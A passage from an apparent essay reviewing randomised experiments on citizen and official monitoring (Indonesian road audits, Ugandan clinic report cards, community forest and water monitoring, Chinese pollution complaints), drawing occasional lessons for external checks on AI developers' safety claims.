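None of the nine figures is statistically significant at the 5% level in this version. The effect of audits on the road as a whole and the effect of invitations on labour come very close, and both are significant once the calculation allows for differences between the teams of engineers. Neither participation treatment had a significant effect on the road as a whole in any version.

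The serious steps were too rare to change this. Villages with comment forms were 3.8 percentage points more likely to take one at some stage, and villages that took one had about 18 points less missing spending. Even if the steps caused all of that difference, the forms would have reduced missing spending through them by only 0.038 × 18, or about 0.7 points. The meetings could also have reduced it by deterring dishonesty beforehand, but they evidently did little of that, so attendance was a misleading measure of the scheme's success.

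### Stolen wages and stolen gravel

Invitations reduced missing labour spending by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the version, but did not change missing materials spending. Materials made up 68% of road spending and unskilled labour only 20%, so even this large reduction hardly affected total missing spending.

Olken's preferred explanation is free-riding. A labourer who learns that the team billed the project for his donated work can demand the money. A villager who proves that gravel is missing gets a slightly better road, but so do 2,500 other adults who did not help. In the volunteer's dilemma, acting is probably worth the trouble for the labourer, but investigating the gravel may not be worth it for any one villager.

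The rival explanation is that wages are easier to observe than materials. Labourers know what they were paid, but few people can tell how much rock lies under a finished road.

Olken offers two pieces of evidence for free-riding, and neither is strong. One is a survey that asked villagers how corrupt they thought the project was. Villagers were more suspicious where the team had marked up the price of materials, but their suspicions had almost no relation to missing wages. This suggests that they did not know more about wages than about materials. However, the teams hardly marked up prices and stole by exaggerating quantities instead. Villagers' suspicions had no relation to missing quantities either, so the survey does not show that they could detect the kind of theft that cost them most.

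The other evidence is that invitations did less to protect wages where more of the labourers came from other villages and could not attend the meetings. This fits the idea that labourers came to fight for their own pay. It also fits the rival explanation, because the absent labourers had both a motive to complain and the knowledge to do so. Olken calls the result speculative. The teams also chose whom to hire, so villages with many outside workers may have differed in other ways.

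The two explanations call for different remedies. If people could see the theft but had no reason to pursue it, paying somebody to check would help even if that person knew no more than the villagers did. If nobody could see it, the checker would need access to the delivery records or the means to dig into the road. With wages, the same people had both the motive and the knowledge, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether either alone would have been enough.

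Most safety claims are more like the gravel, because a skipped test costs users no money they could claim back and leaves no visible trace in the finished product. A contractor checking a payslip, or a customer checking whether a paid service does what the contract promised, is closer to the labourer's position.

### Who handed out the forms

The clearest evidence of capture comes from randomizing who distributed the comment forms. Missing spending on the road fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools sent out the forms, but did not fall at all when neighbourhood heads handed out the same forms. The estimates for schools are imprecise, and most are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference between the two distribution methods is significant at that level in some versions of the analysis but not in others.

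Villagers used the forms to rate the prices paid, the financial management and the quality of construction. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher was better, the average rating was 0.43 when neighbourhood heads gave out the forms and 0.39 when schools did, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. But more money was missing in the villages where neighbourhood heads gave out the forms, so an observer who had only the forms would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

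The likely reason is that neighbourhood heads gave the forms to people who already liked the project. As with the hearing in the theory section, everyone who filled one in may have been honest. Still, a gap of 0.04 in the ratings seems small to explain why one scheme was useful and the other useless. Part of the effect may have come before anyone filled in a form, because a project team has less reason to fear the comments when its allies choose who gets a form.

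The meetings did not show the same pattern of capture. Sending invitations through schools did not significantly change who came, and invitations sent without comment forms had no significant effect on theft, whichever route was used. Independent distributors helped only when people also had a safe way to give their opinions.

### What the audits were worth

Each audit cost $335. Olken adds $134 for the economic damage done by the taxes that paid for it and $31 for the time villagers spent in extra meetings, which makes $500. Officials stole about $468 less per village. That counts as a loss in the calculation too, because the officials would have spent the money on something they valued. Against these costs stand $1,213 in benefits, nearly all from better roads:

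$1,213 − $468 − $500 = $245 net gain per village

The result relies on an estimate that every dollar of stolen material costs a village $3.41, because a thinner road wears out sooner. A cruder comparison without that estimate still favours the audits, since an audit cost $335 and reduced theft by $468. Auditing every project may also be unnecessary. The experiment tested only a 4% and a 100% chance of an audit, but if most of the deterrence comes from the first increases in that chance, auditing a quarter or a half of the villages would bring much of the benefit at a fraction of the price.

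### Do audits crowd out volunteers?

Olken published one average effect for audits and one for each kind of participation. He says in a footnote that he tested whether audits changed the effect of participation on missing wages and materials, and that the differences were mostly not significant, but he does not give the estimates. Leaving them out was normal at the time. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) looked at 27 experiments in leading economics journals that combined treatments in this way, and found that 19 had ignored interactions between the treatments. They include the road experiment in their online appendix and explain that the reported effect of invitations is an average over villages that were certain to be audited and villages that were not, and that the effect may have been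 very different in the two groups.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2025) reanalysed the experiment in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They estimated that the effect of community monitoring on missing spending was more than 90% smaller in villages that also had an audit. They attribute this to crowding out, meaning that villagers left the work to the auditors.

The averages for each group appear in an earlier working paper, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), whose figures may differ slightly from those in the published version. They give the share of road spending that was missing:

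| | No extra participation | Invitations, with or without forms, through schools | The same, through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra audit | 30.3% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.2% |

The top row shows that where no extra audit was planned and schools handled distribution, missing spending was 9 points lower than in villages with no treatment, nearly as large a reduction as audits alone produced. In the bottom row, participation added nothing to the audit's effect.

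This pattern is less certain than it looks in the table. Each of the six groups has only about 80 villages with usable data, and missing spending varied widely between villages. In the 2020 working paper's main estimate, school distribution cut missing spending by 8.3 points in unaudited villages and raised it by 2.4 points in audited ones. The difference between those effects, 10.7 points, is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. Significance at 5% would have required a difference of about 12 points, which is more than the entire effect of participation in unaudited villages. An experiment of this size therefore could not reliably have detected crowding out even if audits had eliminated the benefit of participation.

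The result also depends on how Gonzalez and colleagues grouped the villages, which they decided after they had the data. They merged the villages that had only invitations with those that also had comment forms, then focused on distribution through schools. Both decisions are reasonable, because merging gives larger groups and distribution through schools avoids capture. They also report similar results when the two treatments are kept separate. But Olken had found no significant effect from invitations alone, so the merged figure combines a treatment that seemed to work with one that did not. When they included both distribution routes, the effect was a 4.1-point fall without an audit and a 0.3-point rise with one, and the difference was far from significant. The difference was also not significant when they counted culverts and retaining walls along with the road.

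If audits crowd out volunteers, the effect should be visible at the meetings, where the evidence is mixed. Invitations brought in 13 more ordinary villagers per meeting without an audit and 10.5 more with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall attendance by ordinary villagers was almost the same in the two sets of villages, at 23.9 and 24.5, so the audits did not cause a large drop in attendance. According to the working paper's summary, people in audited villages were significantly less likely to raise corruption, but the paper's estimates do not support this. The two participation treatments made discussions of corruption more common by 2.7 percentage points without an audit and by 2.6 with one.

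The strongest difference is in serious steps, which participation made more common by 2.1 percentage points in unaudited villages and less common by 1.3 points in audited ones. This gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, but such steps were rare, taken at roughly 36 of 963 meetings and 10 of 820. The steps also included asking for an outside audit, and a village already expecting one was unlikely to ask for another.

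Gonzalez and colleagues explain crowding out by what they call non-pivotal participation. In their model, a villager takes part if

λ + Δ × B ≥ c

where c is the cost of taking part, λ is the satisfaction of doing so, B is the villager's benefit from an honestly built road, and Δ is how much the villager thinks that taking part raises the chance of getting one. An audit reduces Δ. Suppose the honest road is worth $20 to a villager who gets no satisfaction from meetings and values an evening at $1. If turning up would raise the chance of an honest road by 10 percentage points, it is worth $2 and the villager goes. If an audit has already made honesty likely and turning up adds only 2 points, it is worth 40 cents and the villager stays at home.

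The logic is sound, but the example works only for an influential villager, because an ordinary person among 2,500 adults can hardly expect to change the outcome with or without an audit. Most attendees probably came because someone had invited them or because they felt they should, and an audit has little effect on either reason, which would explain why attendance barely changed. The theory is more plausible for the few people who might lead a challenge to the team, and these challenges seem to have become rarer.

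The researchers also consider other explanations. Villagers might fear retaliation, but an audit should make speaking safer and so increase participation. Less public-spirited villages might attract more audits, but the lottery that assigned the audits rules that out.

The same results could occur even if volunteers did not slacken. If some officials are easily scared into honesty and others are not, an audit and a well-run comment scheme could deter the same officials. Adding the scheme to an audit would then have no further effect, however hard the villagers worked. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that the missing effect must come from the volunteers' side, since the audits were the same everywhere. But officials also respond to monitoring, and those already deterred by an audit may have had little reason to change their behavior further.

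The distinction matters if governments begin to audit AI developers. Volunteers will still find breaches that auditors miss if the two merely deter the same breaches, but some of those missed breaches will go unnoticed if volunteers withdraw. In the model, people withdraw because they believe the audit is effective, whether or not it is. If the public mistakes an audit of procedure for a full inspection, the audit could therefore discourage outsiders from checking anything else. The Indonesian data are not enough to show that this happens, but they are a reason to make an audit's limits clear.

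Gonzalez and colleagues also claim that community monitoring on its own is as effective as an audit when schools distribute the forms, and almost three times as cost-effective, with a net gain of $714 per village. The two estimated effects are close, at 7.1 and 7.8 points, but each has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points, so they could differ considerably. They calculated the $714 by assuming the same benefits as an audit and no costs except villagers' time. But the organisers also paid $5 to $8 per meeting for extra snacks, and research staff collected the forms, summarised them and read the results aloud. A permanent scheme would have to pay someone to do that work, and it could not save money by giving the job to the village government.

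## Experiments with citizen monitoring of clinics and shared resources

Villagers in Java did little to stop the theft of road materials, but a later trial at Ugandan clinics was much more encouraging. Björkman and Svensson reported in 2009 that a few meetings about the quality of care had cut deaths among young children by about a third. Other researchers have since reanalysed the data and repeated the programme on a larger scale, and their work has weakened the evidence for that result. Trials of citizen monitoring of forests and water have had somewhat better results.

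### Report cards for clinics

The first trial, described in *Power to the people?* (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, 2016), covered 50 clinics in nine districts and about 5,000 nearby households. Eighteen local organisations ran the programme, which began with three meetings. People learned what care they were entitled to and saw a report card on their clinic. The card gave figures on such things as drug supply and how staff dealt with patients, and compared the clinic with others and with national standards. Residents and staff then agreed on a plan to improve the clinic and check its progress, and the organisers returned six months later to review it.

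After a year, the treated clinics served more patients, their staff were absent less often and waits were shorter. They were also more likely to have suggestion boxes, numbered waiting cards and posters on patients' rights. Deaths before the age of five were 144 per 1,000 births in the control communities and an estimated 50 or so fewer per 1,000 in the treated communities.

That estimate was very imprecise. The data were compatible with a range from 103 fewer deaths per 1,000 births to 3 more, and the result was significant only at the 10% level. With so few communities, an estimated fall of less than about 31% would not have been significant even at that level. Significant estimates from studies this small tend to be larger than the true effect, because only large estimates reach significance.

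### What the reanalysis changed

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira obtained the original data and reproduced the main results. Their additional checks supported the claims about health less strongly than the claims about staff.

The vaccination finding had the clearest problem. Björkman and Svensson had credited the programme with higher vaccination rates, but before the first meeting, 77% of children in the treated communities had already received the right number of doses against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus, compared with 68% in the control communities. When Donato and Garcia Mosqueira compared the change in each group over time, they found no measurable effect on the youngest children, who were born after the programme began.

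The figures on child deaths have two weaknesses. Interviewers asked about deaths only in households that had a living child under five, and 42% of households had none, so the survey missed any family whose only young child had died. There is no obvious reason why this would affect treated communities more than control communities, but it makes the measure less reliable. Also, the organisations that ran the meetings had already been working in 64% of the treated communities and 48% of the control ones. Adjusting for that lowered the estimated reduction in deaths from 50 per 1,000 births to 43, and chance alone would produce a difference that large between the groups about one time in five.

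Björkman and Svensson objected that the lottery should have made the earlier presence of these organisations irrelevant. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira replied that researchers routinely adjust for differences that arise by chance. Both points are fair, but the dispute matters less than it seems because the adjustment changed the estimate by only 15%. The original result was so fragile that this small change determined whether it was statistically significant.

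The improvements in staff behaviour held up better, but it is harder to tell whether patients caused them. Björkman and Svensson had argued that clinics improved more where the community monitored more. They measured monitoring by six signs, but staff could have introduced four of them (suggestion boxes, waiting cards and two kinds of poster) unprompted after seeing a bad report card. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira therefore repeated the analysis with only the other two (whether the local council discussed the clinic and whether people received information about its management committee) and still found the link. This is some evidence that pressure from citizens mattered, though few people can have been applying it. About 11% of households in the control communities, where the programme had not taken place, said they knew of it, and the share in the treated communities was only 4.5 percentage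 points higher.

### A larger trial, ten years later

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports on a programme that copied the first one as closely as its organisers could. It started in Uganda in 2014, and the main analysis covers 187 clinics in 16 districts and 7,288 households. The programme again used report cards, this time comparing each clinic with the district average. About 100 people attended a typical community meeting, and staff met separately. About 50 residents and four staff members then met to agree on a "social contract" listing what each side would do. The organisers returned every six months to check progress.

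Raffler and colleagues collected separate data on three ways in which such a programme could improve health. Its designers had in mind citizen pressure, in which people learn that their clinic is performing badly, watch it more closely and press the staff to do better. In that case, monitoring should rise first and care should then improve. Alternatively, the meetings might persuade more sick people to use the clinic instead of treating themselves or visiting a traditional healer, which could improve health even if care stayed the same and nobody monitored the clinic. Staff might also improve care without any extra effort by citizens, because they feel watched or are embarrassed to learn that they compare badly with others.

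The results are consistent with a direct effect on staff. Treatment quality rose by 0.07 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical patient's experience from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. Patients in the treated areas were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say someone had explained their diagnosis clearly, and 1.5 points more likely to have had privacy during the examination. The treated clinics were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs in the previous three months.

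Without the change in drug supplies, the effect on overall quality is no longer significant. This change may also be the most interesting result for a study of monitoring. Staff at Ugandan clinics often stole drugs and sold them through private pharmacies, and 88% of the households surveyed considered this an important reason for poor care. The programme may have discouraged such theft, or it may only have led staff to order new supplies on time, but both were within the staff's control.

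On average, clinic use, child deaths and other health outcomes had not changed either 8 or 20 months after the programme began. Citizens did not monitor the clinics more, either. Of seven measures of monitoring and pressure, five showed no significant change and two worsened, including whether residents thought the community would find out if staff neglected patients. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase in citizen monitoring of more than about 0.06 standard deviations, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered a weak effect. Raffler and colleagues are less certain about how much pressure staff felt, because that measure comes from only 187 clinics.

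Patients became slightly more satisfied even though their health did not improve. They may have noticed that staff treated them better. But studies elsewhere have found that being consulted makes people more satisfied even when nothing else changes, so satisfaction is a poor measure of compliance.

### Why the citizens did not press

Fewer than 20% of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings. Raffler and colleagues doubt that this explains the lack of pressure, because a hundred informed people should be enough to confront a clinic with only a few staff. But at least one person still has to consider acting worth the effort, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

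In Uganda, complaining about a clinic may not have been worth the trouble for anybody, because patients had no way to discipline a nurse who failed to turn up and whoever complained would probably get nothing in return. Patients also could not easily tell who was at fault. A report card can show that a clinic is worse than its neighbours, but the staff can answer that the government sent too few drugs or left posts unfilled, which is often true in a country with a weak state. Outsiders have much the same problem with Anthropic's explanation for its late round of tests, because they would need inside knowledge to judge it.

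Fear could be another reason, since people in a semi-authoritarian country may worry that complaining about a public service will look like opposing the government. But the programme had no more effect on monitoring where the ruling party was weak than where it was strong, which counts against this explanation.

The organisers also invited local health officials to the meetings, and at clinics where officials came, the effect on the quality of treatment nearly doubled. Citizen monitoring did not rise there, so staff were probably reacting to the officials, who formally oversaw the clinics and could discipline their staff. This evidence is only suggestive, because Raffler and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance and the officials chose which meetings to attend. The officials may have preferred clinics where staff were already keen to improve.

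Staff might still improve for a while because they expect pressure from citizens. Raffler and colleagues doubt that this can last once staff discover that nothing happens to those who ignore the report card. In their experiment, however, the effect on quality was about as large at 20 months as at 8 months. But the organisers were still visiting every six months, so staff had not yet had to work without outside attention.

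### Did worse conditions make the first trial work?

In a 2014 paper, Björkman, de Walque and Svensson again stressed the importance of giving people information about performance. But the larger trial also used report cards, so a lack of information cannot explain its weaker results. Raffler and colleagues propose that the results differed because the starting conditions did. Ugandan children were much more likely to die in 2004 than in 2014, so there was more that a simple programme could improve.

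The table compares the two Ugandan trials with similar ones in Sierra Leone, India, Indonesia and Tanzania. The second column gives deaths before age five per 1,000 births in each place when the trial began, and the other columns show whether the trial had a significant beneficial effect.

| Trial | Child deaths per 1,000 births | Citizen pressure | Use of clinics | Quality of treatment | Child mortality |
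|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The evidence for this argument is strongest for clinic use. Three of the six trials increased it, and those three were in the places with the highest child mortality. If the successes were randomly distributed among the trials, this would happen one time in twenty. The evidence on deaths is weaker because only four trials reported them, and two successes would randomly fall in the two worst-off places one time in six. Raffler and colleagues also report the Indian result inconsistently, crediting the trial with lower child mortality in their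 introduction but recording no significant effect in their comparison.

Quality of treatment does not fit the pattern. It improved in both Ugandan trials but not in Sierra Leone, where conditions were worst, or in Tanzania, where child mortality was the same as in Uganda in 2014. Ugandan clinics, or the way the organisers ran the programme there, may matter more than initial conditions. Six trials are too few to settle this, because they differed in many ways besides child mortality.

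Differences within the larger trial give the argument some further support. The programme did significantly reduce child mortality in areas where the first survey had recorded any child deaths, and clinic use rose where mortality had been above the median. Over half of the areas had recorded no deaths, so mortality there could not fall. But the survey covered only about 40 households in each area, so luck must have partly determined which areas recorded a death. The effects on quality also tended to be larger in poorer and more rural places, although those differences were rarely significant.

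If Raffler and colleagues are right, the best health results came mainly from getting more people to use the clinics, rather than from monitoring. This benefit has no counterpart among AI developers, since gaining customers does not make a developer more likely to run the tests it promised. The direct effect on staff is more relevant, because a public comparison of developers might influence their employees even if few customers read it. The Ugandan results suggest that this influence would be small and would mostly affect things employees can change on their own.

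The first trial is still the only one with evidence of citizen pressure, and some of that evidence could reflect what staff did on their own.

### Paid monitors for forests and water

Monitoring seems to work better when a community watches over something it shares. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) combined six randomised trials that followed a common plan. The trials introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Earlier research had mostly studied communities that set up their own monitoring, as in many of Ostrom's cases, and these may be unusually good at cooperating. In these trials, the idea came from outside organisations or governments.

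A policy brief of the same title by Purohit describes the sites.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
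| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

At each site, the organisers chose, trained and paid local monitors to report every month or quarter for at least a year. The findings went to residents through leaflets, posters or meetings, and usually also to whoever managed the resource. The researchers used objective measures to see whether this worked. They tracked forest loss, measured pollutants in the water and used wells' electricity consumption to estimate how much water people pumped.

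Slough and colleagues found that, across the six trials combined, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resources and modestly increased people's satisfaction and knowledge. The effects on use were largest where overuse was most serious, which resembles the argument about starting conditions in the clinic trials. Monitoring did not consistently make residents more willing to protect the resource themselves, as their willingness rose in Liberia but fell in Peru.

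At five of the six sites, at least 80% of communities monitored in every quarter of the year. In Brazil, the rate was low and fell further as the year went on. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were less likely to take part if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. Purohit adds that the partner organisations were less present on the ground there than elsewhere, and that the measuring instruments did not suit every community.

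The most striking reported results came from Peru, where monitors received monthly alerts based on satellite images and went on paid patrols to investigate. Rainforest Foundation, an organisation involved in the project, reports that forest loss was 52% lower in the first year and 21% lower in the second than in similar communities without the programme. Most of the benefit came in communities facing an immediate threat from illegal gold miners, loggers or coca growers. The smaller effect in the second year suggests that the results of one-year trials may not last.

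### Why shared resources may be easier to monitor

Ostrom's work suggests one explanation for the better results. A village forest has few users, and a resident who reports illegal cutting protects their own supply of wood. Neighbours can also put pressure on the culprit without going to court. Patients at Ugandan clinics also had a personal stake in better care, but they had little means of putting pressure on a nurse.

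Uganda's forests provide some evidence that villagers feared one another's reaction. Forest loss in unmonitored places rose relative to control villages, and at least part of the increase seems to have come from members of monitored villages who went elsewhere to avoid sanctions. The monitors could therefore deter people, but measuring only the monitored areas would exaggerate the benefit.

Restraint among neighbours fits less well as an explanation in Peru, where the people cutting down trees came from outside and had no reason to care what the community thought of them. *Satellite based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon* reports that each community decided whether to intervene directly or alert the state authorities. Both options go further than publishing a report. In the Chinese trial, the monitors lived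 in cities and some of the pollution came from industry, so restraint among neighbours can be only part of the explanation there too.

Payment may matter as much as the type of resource. The clinic programmes told people about a problem and relied on volunteers to follow it up. The resource programmes assigned monitoring to particular people, trained them and paid them, which removes most of the free-riding at the checking stage. A foundation could also train and pay people to check AI developers' safety claims without needing legal powers. We can't tell from the six trials how much difference payment made, because none of them compared paid monitors with unpaid ones.

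Monitoring had modest effects on forests and water, and its effect on treatment in the Ugandan clinics was also modest, so the two sets of results differ less than they first appear to.

### Information with and without leverage

The World Bank alone has put about $85 billion into local participation programmes since the early 2000s. Raffler and colleagues describe the evidence for such programmes across health, education and other public services as mixed. Apart from the health trials, they list four studies that found weak effects, including Olken's, and six with more promising results. This count is only a rough guide because it gives small and large studies equal weight and combines very different programmes. One of the more promising programmes sent people in Indonesia cards explaining the food subsidy they were entitled to. A recipient who learns that they should be getting more rice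 has a personal reason to demand it, like the Javanese labourers who wanted their wages.

The effect of school monitoring can depend heavily on its design. In one Ugandan trial, according to Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, giving a school's monitoring committee a scorecard designed by outsiders was much less effective than a version in which the committee took a larger part. In India, a programme to revive village education committees had no effect on how hard teachers worked or how well pupils did. An average of 108 adults came to the meetings in villages of about 360 households, but fewer than 7% of households had heard of the committees the meetings were supposed to promote.

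Fox's point about governments' capacity to respond helps explain this record, since information is more useful to people who can get an official to act on it. Raffler and colleagues cite a study in Uganda in which researchers gave voters information about how their local politicians were performing. This improved the politicians' performance in constituencies with competitive elections, but made no difference where the ruling party's candidate was safe.

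## Experiments in which citizens complain to an authority that can punish

Like the patients at Ugandan clinics, the citizens in some other experiments could not punish anyone themselves, but they complained to officials who could. In China, such complaints greatly reduced industrial pollution, especially when they were public. In Uganda, officials ignored regular reports about badly run village projects but acted when villagers confronted them directly.

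### Posts and phone calls about Chinese factories

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, studied 24,620 plants that produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Instruments at each plant measure its pollution continuously, and local governments publish the hourly readings alongside the legal limits, so anyone can see when a plant breaks the law. More than a third of the plants broke it in 2019.

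A local environmental bureau must send inspectors before it can punish a plant. For a large fine, it must also issue a warning, wait a month and inspect again. Officials told the researchers that local politicians wanted them to go easy on important employers, but also that protests over pollution could end careers. Almost all large plants already had the equipment to meet the limits, but some breached them by switching it off at times to save energy.

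The experiment ran from May to December 2020. A lottery assigned a seventh of the plants to a control group, a seventh to public complaints and the rest to private complaints. Each day, an algorithm listed the plants that had exceeded their limits, and graduate students who did not know which group a plant was in removed false alarms, such as readings from idle plants. Volunteers recruited through three environmental groups then complained about the treated plants, at most once a week per plant. Public complaints were posts on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, that tagged the local bureau. Private complaints used much the same words but went to the bureau by direct message, website or hotline, or to the plant by phone. The volunteers made 2,941 complaints.

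Plants in the control group exceeded a limit on 0.94% of days. Private complaints reduced violations by about a quarter, and public complaints reduced them by 62%. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' gas emissions by 12.2%, and of organic pollution in their waste water by 3.7%, though the second result is significant only at the 10% level. Private complaints had no significant effect on either. The fall in violations came almost entirely from plants that had exceeded a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. Their emissions more often fell below 40% of the limit, rather than settling just under it, as one would expect if the plants had switched their equipment back on.

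This is a very large effect for so few posts. The public group had about 3,500 plants, so a 62% cut means roughly 4,900 fewer days of violations over the eight months. If the volunteers' complaints were spread evenly over the treated plants, about 490 of them were public, and each post prevented about ten days of violations. That is possible, since a plant may exceed its limit for weeks and one inspection can stop it. But Buntaine and colleagues measured the outcome with official readings that the students had not screened, so some of the counted violations may have been false alarms. The results were similar when they excluded readings taken when very little gas was flowing.

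The volunteers spent less than five minutes on each complaint. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that complaining publicly about every violation in China would cost about 170,000 yuan in labour a year and prevent pollution worth at least 360 million yuan, valued at the levies that polluters pay. The estimate leaves out the cost of screening the readings and the plants' cost of running their equipment, but the benefit exceeds the labour cost by enough to cover much of both.

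Few people file such complaints unprompted, even though doing so takes little effort. Other citizens made about 272,000 pollution complaints to the government during the experiment, but only 5,478 concerned the monitored plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes. It took organised volunteers to work through the published data.

### The regulators already knew

Most of the monitoring in the earlier trials was meant to provide new information, such as how much gravel was missing or how a clinic compared with its neighbours. The Chinese bureaus already had the readings. They were also not overwhelmed by cases, since about 230 plants across 333 cities would have been over a limit on an average day, less than one per city. In the deterrence condition, p(qF + R) ≥ G, the instruments had already made exposure (p) likely, but the chance that an authority would act (q)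 was still low. The complaints raised q by giving officials a stronger motive to act.

Each complaint told the bureau that somebody had checked the alarm. This was somewhat useful, because the raw data contained 12,596 violations and the students confirmed only 5,366. But public and private complaints gave the same facts, so this information cannot explain why the public ones worked so much better.

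A second lottery tested the effect of visibility. For half of the public posts, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares. Ordinary posts received fewer than one. Bureaus were about 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts, up from 15.5% of posts, and their replies were twice as long. Documented on-site investigations rose by nearly 65%, or 4 to 5 percentage points. The researchers could count an investigation only if the bureau's reply included proof of it, so part of this increase may reflect better reporting of visits that would have happened anyway. However, plants whose first violation was reported in a promoted post were less likely to commit another violation, which suggests that at least some of the extra effort was real.

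Reply rates were a poor guide to results. The bureaus formally answered 39% of all complaints but only about a fifth of the public ones. Private complaints were therefore answered more often, although they achieved less.

Buntaine and colleagues found little support for several other explanations. The posts did not prompt other citizens to complain about the same plants, and suspicious gaps or dips in the readings did not become more common. Makers of consumer goods responded no more than other plants did, so fear of losing customers was probably not the main cause. Some private messages to bureaus included a threat to go to higher officials or to newspapers, but neither threat had a measurable effect.

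Private complaints to the bureau worked no better than phone calls to the plant. Some managers may respond to being watched even if no official is involved, or a manager who hears from a stranger about an illegal discharge may expect the next call to go to the bureau. In *Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2024) posted requests for improvement to Chinese polluters on online platforms for investors. Violations fell by 4.2%, with the largest reduction where social media amplified the request. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but the gap between 4.2% and 62% is what one would expect if publicity works best when it reaches somebody who can punish.

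### Checking whether pollution moved elsewhere

Complaints might only change which plants inspectors visit. Suppose the treated and control groups of plants each commit ten violations a month, and complaints then draw inspectors away from the control group. If violations fall to five in the treated group and rise to fifteen in the control group, the treated group will have two-thirds fewer violations than the control group, but the total will still be twenty.

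To test whether complaints merely diverted inspectors from control plants, Buntaine and colleagues varied the share of plants that were open to complaints. The share was 95% in a randomly chosen 60% of cities and 70% in the rest. If inspectors were merely being diverted, control plants should have behaved worse in the 95% cities, where complaints could draw inspectors to nearly all the other plants. The researchers found no sign of this. Treated plants had about 20% fewer violations in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, and sulphur dioxide in the cities' air was 3.5% lower, although both differences are significant only at the 10% level.

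The test could not detect displacement that was already complete at 70%, because no city was free of complaints. Control plants were also scarce in the 95% cities, so the estimates for them are imprecise. The air measurements are more reassuring because they come from independent stations and cover pollution from every source. If complaints had only moved pollution from one plant to another, the air would not have improved.

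### Do officials need to fear unrest?

Buntaine and colleagues think the public posts worked because officials saw them as a warning of protest. Bureau chiefs in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is closer, responded more strongly to public complaints than newer chiefs did. Plants in the longer-serving chiefs' cities had also committed more violations before the experiment. Both findings are consistent with ambitious officials tolerating pollution for the sake of growth until the public notices. But the timing of the chiefs' terms was not randomized, so the evidence is only suggestive.

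The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, lists two overall ratings for the paper, 90 and 80 out of 100, compared with a median of 79 for its evaluations. The ratings are a reason to trust the experiment, but they are not evidence that complaints would work as well in another political system.

Ten likes on a complaint would worry few officials in a country where protests are common. Officials there may worry more about elections, lawsuits or questions from legislators, any of which could also push them to respond to complaints. Complaints seem less likely to move an agency whose staff lose nothing by ignoring them.

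When nobody has confirmed the violations beforehand, officials who respond to visibility could send inspectors to a popular complaint instead of a more serious one. The likes in the experiment came from accounts operated by a promotion company, and a polluter's competitor could buy likes just as easily. The bought likes did no harm in the experiment because the students had confirmed every violation before anyone complained.

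### Reports that officials avoided reading

Buntaine and Daniels (2020), in *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, tried to make reports hard to ignore without publicizing them. Bwindi National Park in Uganda shares its entrance fees with the 91 villages on its border, about $1,300 a year for each. Residents choose a project, such as livestock or a water tank, but the money passes through district and subcounty governments. Park officials had earlier estimated that up to 80% of it did not reach the projects.

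Residents of 46 villages chosen by lottery received phone messages every two weeks that named their approved project and its budget, and they answered questions by phone about whether the project was finished and what had gone wrong. The researchers compiled the answers into four monthly reports for each district and highlighted problems that most of a village's respondents had mentioned. The park's chief warden certified the reports, and park staff delivered them by hand to the district's chief administrator. This official controls local spending, can discipline the staff involved and receives a yearly performance rating, and so had both the power and an apparent reason to act. A check of ten villages confirmed that residents had described delays correctly.

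The projects did not improve. In the treated villages, 75% of the projects that inspectors later found were the ones the park had approved, compared with 88% in the control villages. The treated villages would fall that far behind by chance only about 1% of the time. Buntaine and Daniels had planned to test only for improvement, and one of several measures may look bad by chance, so the gap is weak evidence that the reports did harm. But it makes a large undetected benefit unlikely.

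When the researchers asked the three administrators why nothing had happened, all of them claimed not to have seen the reports. Park staff replied that they had delivered every one, explained them by phone and in person, and received confirmation from the administrators. One administrator recalled an assistant saying there was nothing big to attend to, and complained about the small print. Buntaine and Daniels suspect that the administrators avoided learning about the problems because they would then have been responsible for solving them. They may also have read the reports and later denied it to escape blame. Either way, they faced no penalty for ignoring the reports. The park had no authority over them and had not told them what it would do if they failed to act.

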